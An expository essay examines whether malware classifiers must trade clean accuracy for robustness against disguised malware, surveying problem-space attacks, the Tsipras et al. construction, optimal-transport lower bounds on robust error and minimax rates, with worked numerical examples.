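# Whether malware classifiers must trade accuracy for adversarial robustness, and what theory would settle it

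## Malware classifiers, disguised malware and the disputed claim

Malware is software written to do harm, such as by stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or giving an intruder control of a computer. A malware classifier is a program that decides whether a file is malicious or legitimate. Traditional antivirus products compare files with signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known malware. Signatures miss new variants, so vendors have added classifiers that learn from large collections of labelled programs and can recognise malware nobody has seen before.

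Malware authors disguise their programs to evade classifiers. Developers can harden a classifier against disguise, but the hardened classifier often misses more undisguised malware or flags more legitimate software. Some researchers and policy analysts hold that no classifier can be best at both resisting disguise and classifying undisguised programs. Others attribute the lost accuracy to limited data and immature training methods, or to a poor model of what attackers can change.

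### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Static analysis inspects a file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated environment called a sandbox and records what it does. The dispute mostly concerns static classifiers, which are widespread because they are fast and need few resources, as Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*.

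Most static classifiers first measure properties of the file, called features, and list the measurements in a feature vector. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released *EMBER2024*, a dataset covering more than 3.2 million files. Its feature set represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers, which record properties such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the sizes of its sections, details of its digital signature and matches for 76 text patterns.

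*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector in three steps. A function φ turns a program z into a feature vector x = φ(z), a second function turns x into a score between 0 and 1, and the detector calls the program malicious if the score reaches a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more malware but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate programs that the classifier wrongly flags. Drebin, an Android detector that the paper uses as an example, has only yes-or-no features. An entry is 1 if, say, the app requests permission to send text messages, and 0 if it does not. Other detectors do not use hand-made features. MalConv, a neural network, reads about two million raw bytes and learns its own internal features, which take the place of φ(z).

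Malware classifiers learn from labels that come from antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues labelled their dataset using VirusTotal, a site that scans files with about 70 products. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and benign if none did on a rescan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded the rest. Accuracy measured on such data excludes the doubtful cases, so it probably overstates how well a classifier performs. The dataset does include a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every product missed at first, though.

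### Changing a program and changing its features

A Windows program file contains more than the instructions the computer executes. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of 30 detectors by Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, describes the layout. The file opens with a header and a small stub kept for compatibility with DOS, an older operating system, followed by metadata, a table of sections and the sections themselves. It may end with extra bytes that Windows ignores when it loads the program. A malware author can make a function-preserving change, which alters some of these parts or adds new ones without changing what the program does. Additions are generally easier than removals. According to Gimenez and colleagues, off-the-shelf tools can add a section automatically, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who buys malware as a service may not have.

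Much of the theory of disguised inputs comes from work on images, where an attacker has to keep alterations small because a person looking at the picture would notice large ones. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program before running it. Gimenez and colleagues therefore argue that the size of an alteration hardly matters for malware, and that the real limit is which transformations leave the malware working.

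The classifier, however, receives only the feature vector, and changes to a program do not correspond one-to-one with changes to its vector. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalized this relation in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The function φ generally has no inverse, because several programs can share one vector and some vectors belong to no working program. An attacker who changes one feature usually changes others too. For example, adding a call to a system function also requires adding valid parameters and whatever the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. Even a pure addition can lower a feature's value, since extra text of one kind reduces the share of every other byte in the file.

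They also list four conditions that a realistic change to a program must meet. The attacker must have the transformation available, the program must keep its function, the result must look plausible to a human inspector, and the change must survive routine cleaning such as the removal of dead code. They prove that a successful change to the vector, within the limits these conditions imply, is necessary for a successful change to the program. It is not sufficient, because there may be no program that corresponds to the altered vector.

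A theorem or experiment about feature vectors may not carry over to real programs. A classifier that withstands every vector change a real program could produce is safe against real programs. But if it fails on some vector, the failure may be harmless, because there may be no real program with that vector. A study that allows only small changes to the vector can also miss large changes that a real attacker can easily make.

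### The claim

The best-known policy statement of the trade-off appears in Wyatt Hoffman's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a December 2021 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Hoffman writes that defenders need to identify both generic attacks and attacks aimed at the machine-learning model itself, but that a system "can't be optimized for both at the same time". His example is an antivirus system that identifies 99 percent of malware, but which attackers can easily evade by camouflaging their malware. Hardening the system might close this gap but make it less accurate at identifying malware in general.

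Hoffman attributes the trade-off to shortcuts in the data. An image classifier may learn to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Training it to ignore snow makes it harder to fool, but also removes a clue that was usually useful. In a real case he cites, researchers reverse-engineered a commercial antivirus product and found that it strongly associated certain character sequences with legitimate files, so malware containing those sequences passed as benign.

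The case shows that an accurate product can be fragile, but not that a more robust product would have to be less accurate. For that claim, Hoffman relies mainly on *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which proves a trade-off for one artificial data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues write that the two goals "might be fundamentally at odds", and that the right set of alterations to consider depends on the domain. Hoffman also cites an experiment by Carlos Novo and Ricardo Morla on malware's network traffic, in which hardening improved the detection of altered traffic but worsened the detection of unaltered traffic. His flat "can't" is stronger than this evidence supports, and he acknowledges that "we are still learning" about the trade-off, especially about how it might appear in cybersecurity, which accounts for only a tiny fraction of robustness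 research.

The 99 percent figure is also weak because it covers only malware. A classifier that flagged every file would catch all malware, disguised or not, but would be useless. Any serious version of the claim has to account for errors on legitimate software too.

Luca Demetrio of the University of Genoa, who develops software for testing malware detectors against attack, gave a practitioner's version of the claim in his 2025 talk *Pick Two*. He wants detectors to have robustness, accuracy and generalisation. By generalisation he largely means that the detector has learned something relevant rather than an accident of its training data. He writes in his slides only that it is "always complicated" to gain all three, which is weaker than the strict limit his title suggests, and he attributes this to the difficulty of training on complex data. In his own comparison, detectors with hand-made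 features were very accurate and also more robust than networks that read raw bytes, though they were hard to inspect. This result runs against a simple opposition between accuracy and robustness.

The same pattern appears in *EXE-Bench*, by Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues. It describes an "inevitable trade-off" in certified detectors, which come with a proof that a stated set of alterations cannot change the verdict. Yet an uncertified detector, a set of decision trees using an earlier version of the EMBER features, ranked first on both unaltered programs and robustness. It scored 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines missed malware with false alarms, and 0.80 on a robustness scale from 0 to 1. MalConv also scored 0.99 on unaltered programs, but only 0.18 on robustness. So among existing designs, higher accuracy does not always come with lower robustness. A trade-off could still exist beyond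 these designs, because some untested classifier might be more robust than the decision trees but less accurate.

### Clean risk, robust risk and the trade-off

Settling whether such a classifier must exist requires exact definitions. Those used here follow *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026), except in the changes an attacker can make to an input. The paper allows any change within a fixed distance, but for malware the natural choice is a set of changes that preserve the program's function.

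Let z be a program and y its true label, 1 for malware and 0 for legitimate software, and let pairs (z, y) follow some probability distribution P. Let A(z) be the set of programs that the attacker can turn z into, including z itself. For a classifier f:

Clean risk: R(f) = P[ f(z) ≠ y ]

Robust risk: R_A(f) = P[ f(z′) ≠ y for at least one z′ in A(z) ]

Clean accuracy is 1 − R(f), and robust accuracy is 1 − R_A(f). If attackers alter only malware, A(z) contains only z when z is a legitimate program, so false alarms count the same in both risks.

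The Bayes rule f* is the classifier with the lowest possible clean risk. If η(z) is the probability that a program z is malicious given everything observable about it, then f* flags z when η(z) ≥ 1/2 and passes it otherwise. It can still make mistakes, because two programs with the same observable features may have different labels.

There is a trade-off if no single classifier reaches both the minimum of R and the minimum of R_A. The cost of robustness is the clean accuracy that one gives up by insisting on the best robust accuracy:

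Cost = min { R(f) : f has the lowest possible R_A } − R(f*)

Provided both minima exist, a trade-off is present when this cost is above zero and absent when it is zero.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and people sometimes take this for the trade-off. It follows at once from the definition. The attacker may leave the program alone, so every mistake on an unaltered program is also a mistake in the worst case. An exact identity, which Zhang and colleagues draw from earlier work, makes the gap explicit:

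R_A(f) = R(f) + P[ f(z) = y, but f(z′) ≠ y for some z′ in A(z) ]

The last term is the share of programs that the classifier gets right until someone alters them. Because it describes only one classifier, it can't show a trade-off, which requires comparing accuracy and robustness across different classifiers.

Robust accuracy can be lower than clean accuracy without any trade-off between them. Suppose there are 50 legitimate programs and 50 malicious ones. Of the malicious programs, 45 carry a mark that the attacker cannot remove, and the other five carry a removable mark. No legitimate program has either mark. Flagging every marked program gives 100 percent clean accuracy and 95 percent robust accuracy. No rule has higher robust accuracy, because catching the last five after their marks are removed would mean flagging all 50 legitimate programs. The same rule is therefore best on both measures,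 despite the five-point gap.

Suppose instead that the only clue is a mark found on 45 of the legitimate programs and five of the malicious ones, and that the attacker can add it but not remove it. The Bayes rule passes marked programs and flags the rest, for a clean accuracy of 90 percent. Once every malicious program has the mark, the rule is right only about the 45 marked legitimate programs, so its robust accuracy is 45 percent. Flagging every program gives a clean and robust accuracy of 50 percent, and no rule has higher robust accuracy. In this case there is a trade-off, because maximizing robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by 40 points.

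Measured robustness can also be higher than true robustness, because nobody can try every program in A(z). *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), for example, measures the share of malware still detected under the worst of the attacks available to the testers. The true share could be lower under an attack they didn't try.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

People who call the loss unavoidable may mean that it occurs with current models and training methods. Experiments on hardened malware detectors can establish this only for the methods they include. The range of available models also matters in theory. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) note that earlier incompatibility results concern simple families of classifiers. For rich families, they prove a limit on how much geometric accuracy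 is lost. If ε is the attacker's budget, the robust classifier's decision boundary lies within a distance of order √ε or ε from that of the Bayes rule, depending on how regular the Bayes rule is.

A trade-off can also be called unavoidable if every learner with a finite amount of data faces it, whatever its method. Zhang and colleagues prove that, over a certain range of attack strengths, no learner can have both the best guaranteed rate of improvement in clean risk and the best guaranteed rate in robust risk. In their one-dimensional example with n training examples, the best robust excess risk, meaning robust risk minus the Bayes rule's clean risk, shrinks like n^(−3/8). Requiring the best clean rate slows this to n^(−1/3). The ratio of the slower rate to the faster one grows as n^(1/24), which is less than two at a million examples, ignoring constants, and both quantities still go to zero.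 Those who attribute the loss to limited data, models and training accept that learners or current methods suffer it, but deny that it must persist as data, models and training improve.

In the strongest sense of the claim, the trade-off holds for every possible classifier, even one whose designer knows the distribution P completely. Only P and A(z) matter in that case, so more data cannot help. The argument that attackers can alter much of the evidence separating malware from legitimate software is a claim of this kind, and so is the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. The main reply is that robustness should depend on what an attacker can really do to a program. It also applies to every possible classifier, but it replaces A(z) with a more realistic set. Zhang and colleagues also show that for some distributions, even when P is fully known, the best robust risk stays above the Bayes rule's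 clean risk. This is the same kind of gap as the five-point gap in the first invented case, and it does not by itself establish a trade-off.

A proof that every possible classifier must trade accuracy for robustness would also apply to all learners and all current methods. A trade-off found in today's detectors, or in every learner with a million examples, would not rule out a classifier that is best at both. Arguments from computation and undecidability raise a separate difficulty, since such a classifier might exist as a mathematical function that no program could compute in a reasonable time, or at all.

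## The case for an unavoidable cost: evidence that attackers can alter

The strongest argument for an unavoidable trade-off is that some features separate malware from legitimate software well but are alterable, meaning that an attacker can change their values without breaking the malware. A classifier that relies on such a feature fails once attackers change it. Ignoring the feature protects against this attack but lowers accuracy on unaltered programs, and no amount of data or training can recover that loss.

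Classifiers rely on features that attackers can alter, as the commercial antivirus product in Hoffman's brief did. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) reports a test of a regression model on a collection that was half malware. The model's accuracy fell to 53 percent when the attacker altered one feature and to 42 percent when the attacker altered four. Whether a more robust model would have been less accurate on unaltered programs depends on how well the features that attackers cannot alter identify malware on their own.

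### A two-feature example

Suppose malicious and legitimate programs are equally common, and a classifier uses only two features. The attacker cannot alter feature s, which appears in 80 percent of malware and 10 percent of legitimate software. Feature g is benign-looking content that the attacker can add but not remove, and it appears in 10 percent of malware and 90 percent of legitimate software. The two features are independent within each class. Out of 100 malicious and 100 legitimate programs, the combinations occur as follows.

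| Features present | Malicious | Legitimate | Most accurate verdict | Most robust verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s only | 72 | 1 | flag | flag |
| s and g | 8 | 9 | pass | flag |
| neither | 18 | 9 | flag | pass |
| g only | 2 | 81 | pass | pass |

The Bayes rule picks the more common class in each row. It therefore ignores s and flags every program without g, as it did in the earlier case where the only clue was a mark that attackers could add. Its accuracy is also the same, at 90 percent on unaltered programs and 45 percent once attackers add g to all their malware.

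To do better under attack, a classifier has to stop treating the absence of g as a sign of malware. A rule that flags programs without g, but passes otherwise similar programs with g, catches nothing once attackers add g, and it still raises false alarms on legitimate programs that lack g. The best robust rule uses s alone. It catches 80 malicious programs and passes 90 legitimate ones whatever the attacker does, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 85 percent.

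Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by five percentage points. Most of this loss comes from programs with neither feature. The robust rule passes these programs, missing 18 malicious ones to avoid nine false alarms. The Bayes rule flags them, which is more accurate as long as nobody adds g.

The trade-off disappears if s instead appears in 95 percent of malware and 5 percent of legitimate software, even though g is as informative and as easy to forge as before. Among programs with both features, 9.5 are now malicious for every 4.5 that are legitimate, so the Bayes rule flags them. Among programs with neither, 4.5 are malicious for every 9.5 that are legitimate, so it passes them. The Bayes rule therefore follows s in every row and scores 95 percent on both measures.

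The results differ because, when both features are present, g outweighs s in the first version but not in the second. Finding g multiplies the odds that a program is legitimate by nine. Finding s multiplies the odds that it is malicious by eight in the first version and by 19 in the second. Giving up alterable evidence reduces accuracy only when that evidence would overturn the verdict based on unalterable evidence, not when it merely makes the classifier more confident in the same verdict.

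Overturning a verdict does not always reduce accuracy either. It did not in the earlier case with removable marks, because no legitimate program carried a mark, so flagging marked programs raised no false alarms. The argument from forgeable evidence therefore depends on how strong the alterable evidence is, how strong the rest is, and how common malware is, since rarer malware would change the odds in every row.

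### A distribution with a proven cost

Tsipras and colleagues built a distribution in which evidence that attackers can alter almost always indicates the correct label. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and +1 can stand for malware. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of k further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With k = 10,000 and η = 0.03, for example, any one of these weak features is nearly useless for predicting y. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99 percent of the time.

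The attacker may shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 in this case. That is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that together they look exactly like features of the other class. It is far too little to turn x₁ from +1 into −1. The theorem states that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

The proof needs only two probabilities. Let u be the probability that the classifier contradicts x₁ when the weak features come from the class that x₁ indicates. Let v be the probability that it follows x₁ when the weak features come from the other class. On unaltered data, x₁ is right with probability p, and the weak features always come from the true class. The classifier then errs if it contradicts both kinds of evidence, or if it follows x₁ in the cases where x₁ is wrong:

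Clean error = p·u + (1 − p)·v

The attack reverses the weak features. Where x₁ is right, the weak features now disagree with it, and the classifier is correct only if it follows x₁. Where x₁ is wrong, the weak features now support the error, and the classifier is correct only if it contradicts them all:

Robust accuracy ≤ p·v + (1 − p)·u

Since p is at least one half, the right-hand side of the second line is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, which proves the theorem.

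If p = 0.95 and clean accuracy is 99 percent, then δ = 0.01. The weak features conflict with x₁ in 5 percent of unaltered cases and are right in nearly all of them. To keep its errors to 1 percent, the classifier can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, conflicts make up 95 percent of cases, and x₁ is right in every one. The classifier still follows x₁ in at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 percent. If clean accuracy is 96 percent, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76 percent.

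The fall to 19 percent is large, but robustness in this distribution requires giving up only about five points of clean accuracy. A classifier that uses x₁ alone scores 95 percent on both measures, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy. The theorem shows how quickly robustness disappears as a designer pursues the last few points of clean accuracy.

The proof holds however the classifier was trained. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a standard linear method, given the whole distribution, picks a rule with clean accuracy above 99 percent and robust accuracy below 1 percent. Training the same method against the attacker yields the rule with 95 percent on both. Their image experiments also suggest a trade-off. Adversarial training, which uses examples altered to fool the classifier, improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples, but usually reduced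 clean accuracy with the full training sets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, clean accuracy fell from 92.2 to 79.6 percent at the largest per-pixel limit on the attacker's changes. If the loss came only from a shortage of data, we would expect it to shrink as data grew. The experiments cover only one family of training methods, though, so they can't show that every method would lose as much.

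### How much the construction assumes

The theorem proves that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy on some distributions, but it gives no reason to think that malware follows one of them. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed that no classifier for their task is both robust and very accurate. Their task has only one feature that the attacker cannot reverse, and that feature is wrong 5 percent of the time. With three independent features of that quality, a majority vote would be right 99.3 percent of the time, and robustness would reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point. The loss for malware detectors depends on how much evidence they can collect that attackers cannot alter, which cannot be determined from an invented distribution.

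The construction also lets the attacker alter both classes, whereas malware authors have no evident reason to disguise other people's legitimate software. If only malware changes, the same argument caps the robust accuracy of a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy at 68 percent instead of 19. Much of the difference arises because the legitimate programs, half the total, stay unchanged. The designer can also choose a better compromise, a rule that flags a program if either x₁ or the average of the weak features indicates malware. With η = 3/√k, as in the numbers above, its clean accuracy is about 97.4 percent and its robust accuracy 94.9 percent. Compared with the rule based on x₁ alone, it gives up a tenth of a point of robust accuracy and recovers about half of the lost clean accuracy.

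Whether there is a trade-off also depends on which changes the attacker can make. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the best classifier for two normally distributed classes with the same spread and opposite means. If the features are independent and equally noisy, an attacker who can shift each one by up to β can remove the difference between the classes in every feature whose mean is smaller than β in size. The most accurate rule uses those features and the most robust rule drops them, so there is a trade-off. But if the attacker's limit has the same shape as the spread of the data, a single rule is best at every attack strength and there is no trade-off.

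An attacker may instead be able to rewrite any feature completely, but only a limited number of them. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) analyses this case for d features, each with a signal of order 1/√d, about as weak as those of Tsipras and colleagues. If the attacker can rewrite well under √d features, some classifier does as well as if there were no attacker, in the limit of many features. If the attacker can rewrite well over √d, no classifier beats guessing. For 10,000 features, the threshold is around 100. A robust classifier therefore need not ignore alterable features if the attacker can change only a few of them. But malware authors may exceed the threshold if they can add benign-looking content in bulk, because one addition can change many features at once.

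*A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) states the conclusion far more generally. It mentions malware detection as an application and argues that classifiers "inevitably become more sensitive to adversarial manipulation" as designers optimize accuracy. The proof covers a classifier whose input is a single number. The paper defines sensitivity as the rate at which accuracy changes when the parameters of the two class distributions change slightly. It shows that, under mild conditions, moving the decision boundary away from its most accurate position can reduce this sensitivity.

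The proof doesn't establish that a malware detector must give up a noticeable amount of clean accuracy to resist disguise. Accuracy hardly changes near a smooth peak, so moving the boundary slightly from its most accurate position barely reduces accuracy. The proof also considers a slight drift in the distributions, which is a different threat from an attacker who makes the worst permitted change to each program.

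### Matching malware with legitimate software

Bhagoji and colleagues give a more general result that applies to any distribution and almost any set of permitted changes. They consider pairs of examples, one from each class. If an attacker can make the two examples identical, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The minimum robust error therefore rises with the number of such pairs that can be formed without using any example twice.

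They find the best pairing with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Moving an example onto one from the other class costs 0 if the attacker can make the two identical, and 1 otherwise. Let C be the lowest average cost. When the two classes are equally common,

Lowest robust error = (1 − C) / 2

where 1 − C is the largest share of each class that can be paired at no cost. The formula is exact, because some classifier reaches this error. For finite collections it amounts to a known theorem about graphs, the König–Egerváry theorem. The largest number of separate pairs equals the smallest number of examples that includes at least one member of every possible pair. The best classifier gets exactly those examples wrong and is right about all the others.

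*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof for attackers who can move an example by up to ε. Such an attacker can make two examples identical if they are at most 2ε apart, by moving each one halfway. When ε is zero, only examples that are already identical can form pairs, and the formula gives the Bayes error, the error rate of the Bayes rule on unaltered data. The attacker's only effect is to make more pairs possible.

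In both papers the attacker can alter either class. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* instead considers an attacker who modifies only the bad instances, as in fraud and spam, and this fits malware better. The matching argument needs one adjustment. A malicious program and a legitimate one now form a pair only if the attacker can give the malware the same features as the legitimate program, which stays as it is. If the classifier flags those features, it raises a false alarm on the legitimate program. If it passes them, the malware escapes. Let M be the largest share of each class that can be paired in this way. For equally common classes,

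Lowest robust error = M / 2

The first two-feature example provides a check. The attacker can add g but cannot change s, so any malware can be made to match a legitimate program that has g and the same value of s. Malware without g already matches legitimate programs that lack g and have the same value of s. Among programs with s, 80 are malicious and 10 are legitimate, which gives 10 pairs. Among those without s, 20 are malicious and 90 are legitimate, which gives 20. That makes 30 pairs per 100 programs of each class, so M = 0.30 and the lowest robust error is 0.15, which agrees with the 85 percent robust accuracy of the rule based on s.

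Without an attacker, only programs in the same row of the table can form pairs, which leaves 1 + 8 + 9 + 2 = 20 pairs and a Bayes error of 0.10. The attacker therefore adds ten pairs. In the second version, where s appears in 95 percent of malware and 5 percent of legitimate software, there are ten pairs whether or not the attacker can add g.

The formula sets a ceiling on robust accuracy, but it does not by itself measure how much accuracy on unaltered programs a classifier must give up to be robust. In the first two-feature example, that loss happens to equal the five-point rise in the lowest possible error, because the best robust rule performs equally well on altered and unaltered programs. In the case with removable marks, the lowest possible error also rises by five points, from zero, but the classifier loses no accuracy on unaltered programs.

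### Applying the bound to data

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for pairs of image classes, using 2,000 training images from each class. They measured the distance between every two images from different classes, marked the pairs close enough for the attacker to make identical, and ran a standard matching algorithm on those pairs. An adversarially trained network under attack had a higher error than the bound, and the gap grew with the attacker's budget. The overlap in those images therefore accounted for only part of the network's robust error. For attackers who could make a small change to every pixel, the chosen classes were so well separated that the bound was of little use.

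The same calculation would be harder for malware because it would first require determining whether function-preserving changes can give a particular malicious program the features of a particular legitimate one. The distance between their feature vectors is not enough to determine this, since a large addition may be easy while a small removal may be impossible.

The lowest robust error on a sample is on average no higher than the true minimum, and often lower, because a classifier can fit the accidents of the sample. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, bound the excess robust risk of the classifier with the lowest robust error on a sample of n examples. For three or more features, their general guarantee shrinks like n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With the 2,568 features of EMBER2024, ten times as much data would tighten this guarantee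 by less than a tenth of one percent. The actual excess risk may shrink much faster, and Kim and Kwon give a better rate for data that vary in fewer effective dimensions. Still, a general guarantee of this kind cannot justify estimating the overlap between malware and legitimate software from a sample.

Their theorems also require an attack cost that rises smoothly with the size of the change. With a hard limit on changes instead, the lowest possible error can jump. In one of their examples, three classes each consist of a single point, and an attacker can only just move all three to the same place, so the lowest possible error is two thirds. If one point starts even slightly further away, that error drops to one third. A list of function-preserving changes is a hard limit, since a change is either on the list or not. Estimates for malware could therefore depend heavily on a few borderline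 judgements about what an attacker can do.

Other recent work extends the bound without removing these difficulties. Kim and Kwon treat two classes of unequal size as a partial transport problem, in which some examples remain unmatched. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, cover any number of classes and many ways of scoring a classifier's predicted probabilities. Their results would suit detectors that name a malware family or report a degree of suspicion. Their bounds hold for every type of classifier, as do those in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). A developer could use such a bound to judge whether a hardened detector has room to improve, provided the set of permitted changes is right.

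### Class overlap and certified accuracy

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) examine how much the overlap between classes that causes the Bayes error also limits certified robust accuracy. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier provably gets right under every permitted change.

They model a demand for robustness by spreading each example's label evenly over all the inputs within the attacker's reach. This blurs the boundary between classes, and they prove that the blurred distribution has a Bayes error at least as high as the original's. The Bayes error rose from 5.39 to 9.66 percent in one artificial two-class dataset, but only from 8.54 to 9.24 percent in another.

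Zhang and Sun's sharpest theorem relies on an unusually strict definition of robustness. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that conflicting claims in this field often come from different definitions. The usual definition compares the classifier's output on an altered input with the label of the original. Another compares it with the true label of the altered input. Zhang and Sun require the classifier to satisfy both, so an input that occurs with two different labels always counts as a failure. They derive from this that, with two classes, the lowest robust error is at least twice the Bayes error.

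The first two-feature example shows why this limit does not carry over to the usual definition. The Bayes error there is 10 percent, so the strict limit would be at least 20 percent, but the rule based on s has an error of only 15 percent under the worst attack. Every combination of features in the example occurs in both classes, so under the strict definition no classifier could be robust on any program. Malware detectors often have to judge programs from incomplete features, so the strict definition would count many of their correct and stable verdicts as failures.

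Zhang and Sun also offer a formula for the usual definition. For CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range, it gives a ceiling of 67.49 percent. They report that certified methods improved from 53.89 percent in 2017 to 62.84 percent in 2023. The ceiling depends on estimates of how images are distributed, which are hard to make for data with thousands of dimensions, so these figures may not show that progress is approaching a natural limit.

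The formula also does not give a true upper limit in general. On one of the artificial two-class datasets, Zhang and Sun's trained classifier reached a certified accuracy of 32.35 percent, and they report that their ceilings were at most about seven points above what the classifiers achieved, which puts this ceiling at about 39 percent or lower. But with two classes, a classifier that always predicts the more common one is right at least half the time, and altering the input cannot change its prediction. Its certified accuracy would therefore exceed the supposed ceiling by at least ten points. For this reason, the figure for CIFAR-10 does not prove that certified methods are close to a true limit.

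A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), relaxes the requirement so that a classifier needs to withstand only most of the possible changes. It derives the best decision rule for this requirement and shows that the Bayes error still limits robust accuracy. The limit corresponds to the one for withstanding all changes of a much smaller size. The relaxed requirement suits random disturbances better than malware, because an attacker who can test many altered versions needs only one that evades the classifier.

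## Theorems about small perturbations, and whether they reach malware

Applying the matching bound to malware requires knowing which malicious programs an attacker can make look like which legitimate ones. Other theorems avoid this requirement by assuming that an attacker can move any input a short distance in any direction. They cover very broad classes of classifiers, and some cover every classifier, but several rest on assumptions that suit images better than programs.

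### Inputs near a decision boundary

Zhang and colleagues relate a classifier's robust risk to the number of inputs that lie near its decision boundary. Let B(f) be the probability that the attacker can change the verdict of classifier f on a randomly drawn input. Let E₀(f) be the excess clean risk of f and E_A(f) its excess robust risk, both measured from the clean risk of the Bayes rule. For every classifier and every distribution,

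½ [E₀(f) + B(f)] ≤ E_A(f) ≤ E₀(f) + B(f)

The proof considers each input separately. If no permitted change alters the verdict, the input adds only its ordinary excess risk. If some change alters the verdict, the attacker can always cause an error, because one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The Bayes rule errs on such an input at most half the time, so the excess risk there is between one half and one.

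Zhang and colleagues state the result for changes within a fixed distance, but this argument would work for any set of permitted changes, except that the lower bound fails when the attacker alters only malware. Suppose a detector flags every program that contains a certain malicious component, which all malware needs and no legitimate program has. Anyone could change the verdict on a legitimate program by adding the component, so B(f) is at least one half if the classes are equally common, and the lower bound would put the excess robust risk at 25 percent or more. But malware authors gain nothing from getting legitimate software flagged, so the detector's true robust error is zero. The upper bound still holds in this setting.

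### Erasing or retaining small regions

Reducing the number of inputs near the boundary can lower clean accuracy. For example, legitimate programs might slightly outnumber malicious ones within a narrow range of a single feature's values, while malware is more common on either side. A classifier can erase this range by flagging everything in it, which loses a little clean accuracy, or retain it and leave the inputs near its edges open to attack. Zhang and colleagues call this the "erase-or-retain" mechanism.

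Suppose the pocket has width h, and the probability η that a program is malicious differs from one half by about h^β inside it. Ignoring constants, erasing the pocket adds h × h^β = h^(β+1) to the clean risk. Keeping it adds about r to the robust risk, where r is the distance the attacker can move an input. With β = 1, erasing adds less risk than keeping if the pocket is narrower than about √r, which is also one of the scales in the boundary limit of Morris and colleagues. For a pocket of width 0.01, this happens once r exceeds about 0.0001.

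From this mechanism Zhang and colleagues derive minimax rates, which describe the best guarantee any learner can give for the least favourable distribution in a class. They assume the following:

- The d features take values from 0 to 1, and their joint density lies between two positive constants everywhere in that cube.
- η varies smoothly along each feature j, with exponent β_j. For an exponent of at most 1, this means that moving a distance t along the feature changes η by at most a constant times t^(β_j).
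- Doubtful inputs are rare. For some α > 0, the probability that η lies within t of one half is at most C·t^α for every t > 0.
- αβ̄ ≤ d and α·min(1, β₊) ≤ 1, where β̄ is the harmonic mean of the exponents and β₊ is the largest.
- The attacker can move any input, from either class, by a straight-line distance of up to r ≤ 1 within the cube.

With n training examples and a large enough constant C, the best guaranteed excess robust risk is then of order

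n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)) + ψ(r)

The first term comes from limited data and vanishes as n grows. The second comes from the attack and remains even if the learner knows the distribution. When αβ₋ < 1, where β₋ is the smallest exponent, ψ(r) = r^(β₋(1+α)/(β₋+1)). Otherwise ψ(r) is of order r, with an extra logarithmic factor when αβ₋ = 1 and β₋ > 1. Extra smoothness in the other features therefore helps the learner use its data but does not reduce the order of the attack term.

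### A limit on learners

The trade-off theorem adds two conditions, β₋ ≤ 1 and αβ₋ < 1. It concerns how low the excess robust risk can be when the learner's expected excess clean risk is capped at ε for every distribution in the class. The cap must be at least a constant times the data term above, because no learner can guarantee excess clean risk of a lower order. The data term stays the same, but the attack term depends on ε.

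| Cap ε on excess clean risk | Attack term | Attack term if α = 1/2 and β₋ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to r^(β₋(1+α)) | r^(αβ₋) | r^(1/2) |
| Between the other two ranges | r·ε^(−(1−αβ₋)/(β₋(1+α))) | r·ε^(−1/3) |
| Above r^(β₋(1+α)/(β₋+1)) | r^(β₋(1+α)/(β₋+1)) | r^(3/4) |

In the middle range, a learner can buy robustness by accepting more clean error. A corollary identifies the attack radii at which a learner with the best clean rate cannot also have the best robust rate. They are the radii that shrink towards zero as n grows, but much more slowly than

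n^(−β̄(β₋+1)/(β₋(2β̄+d)))

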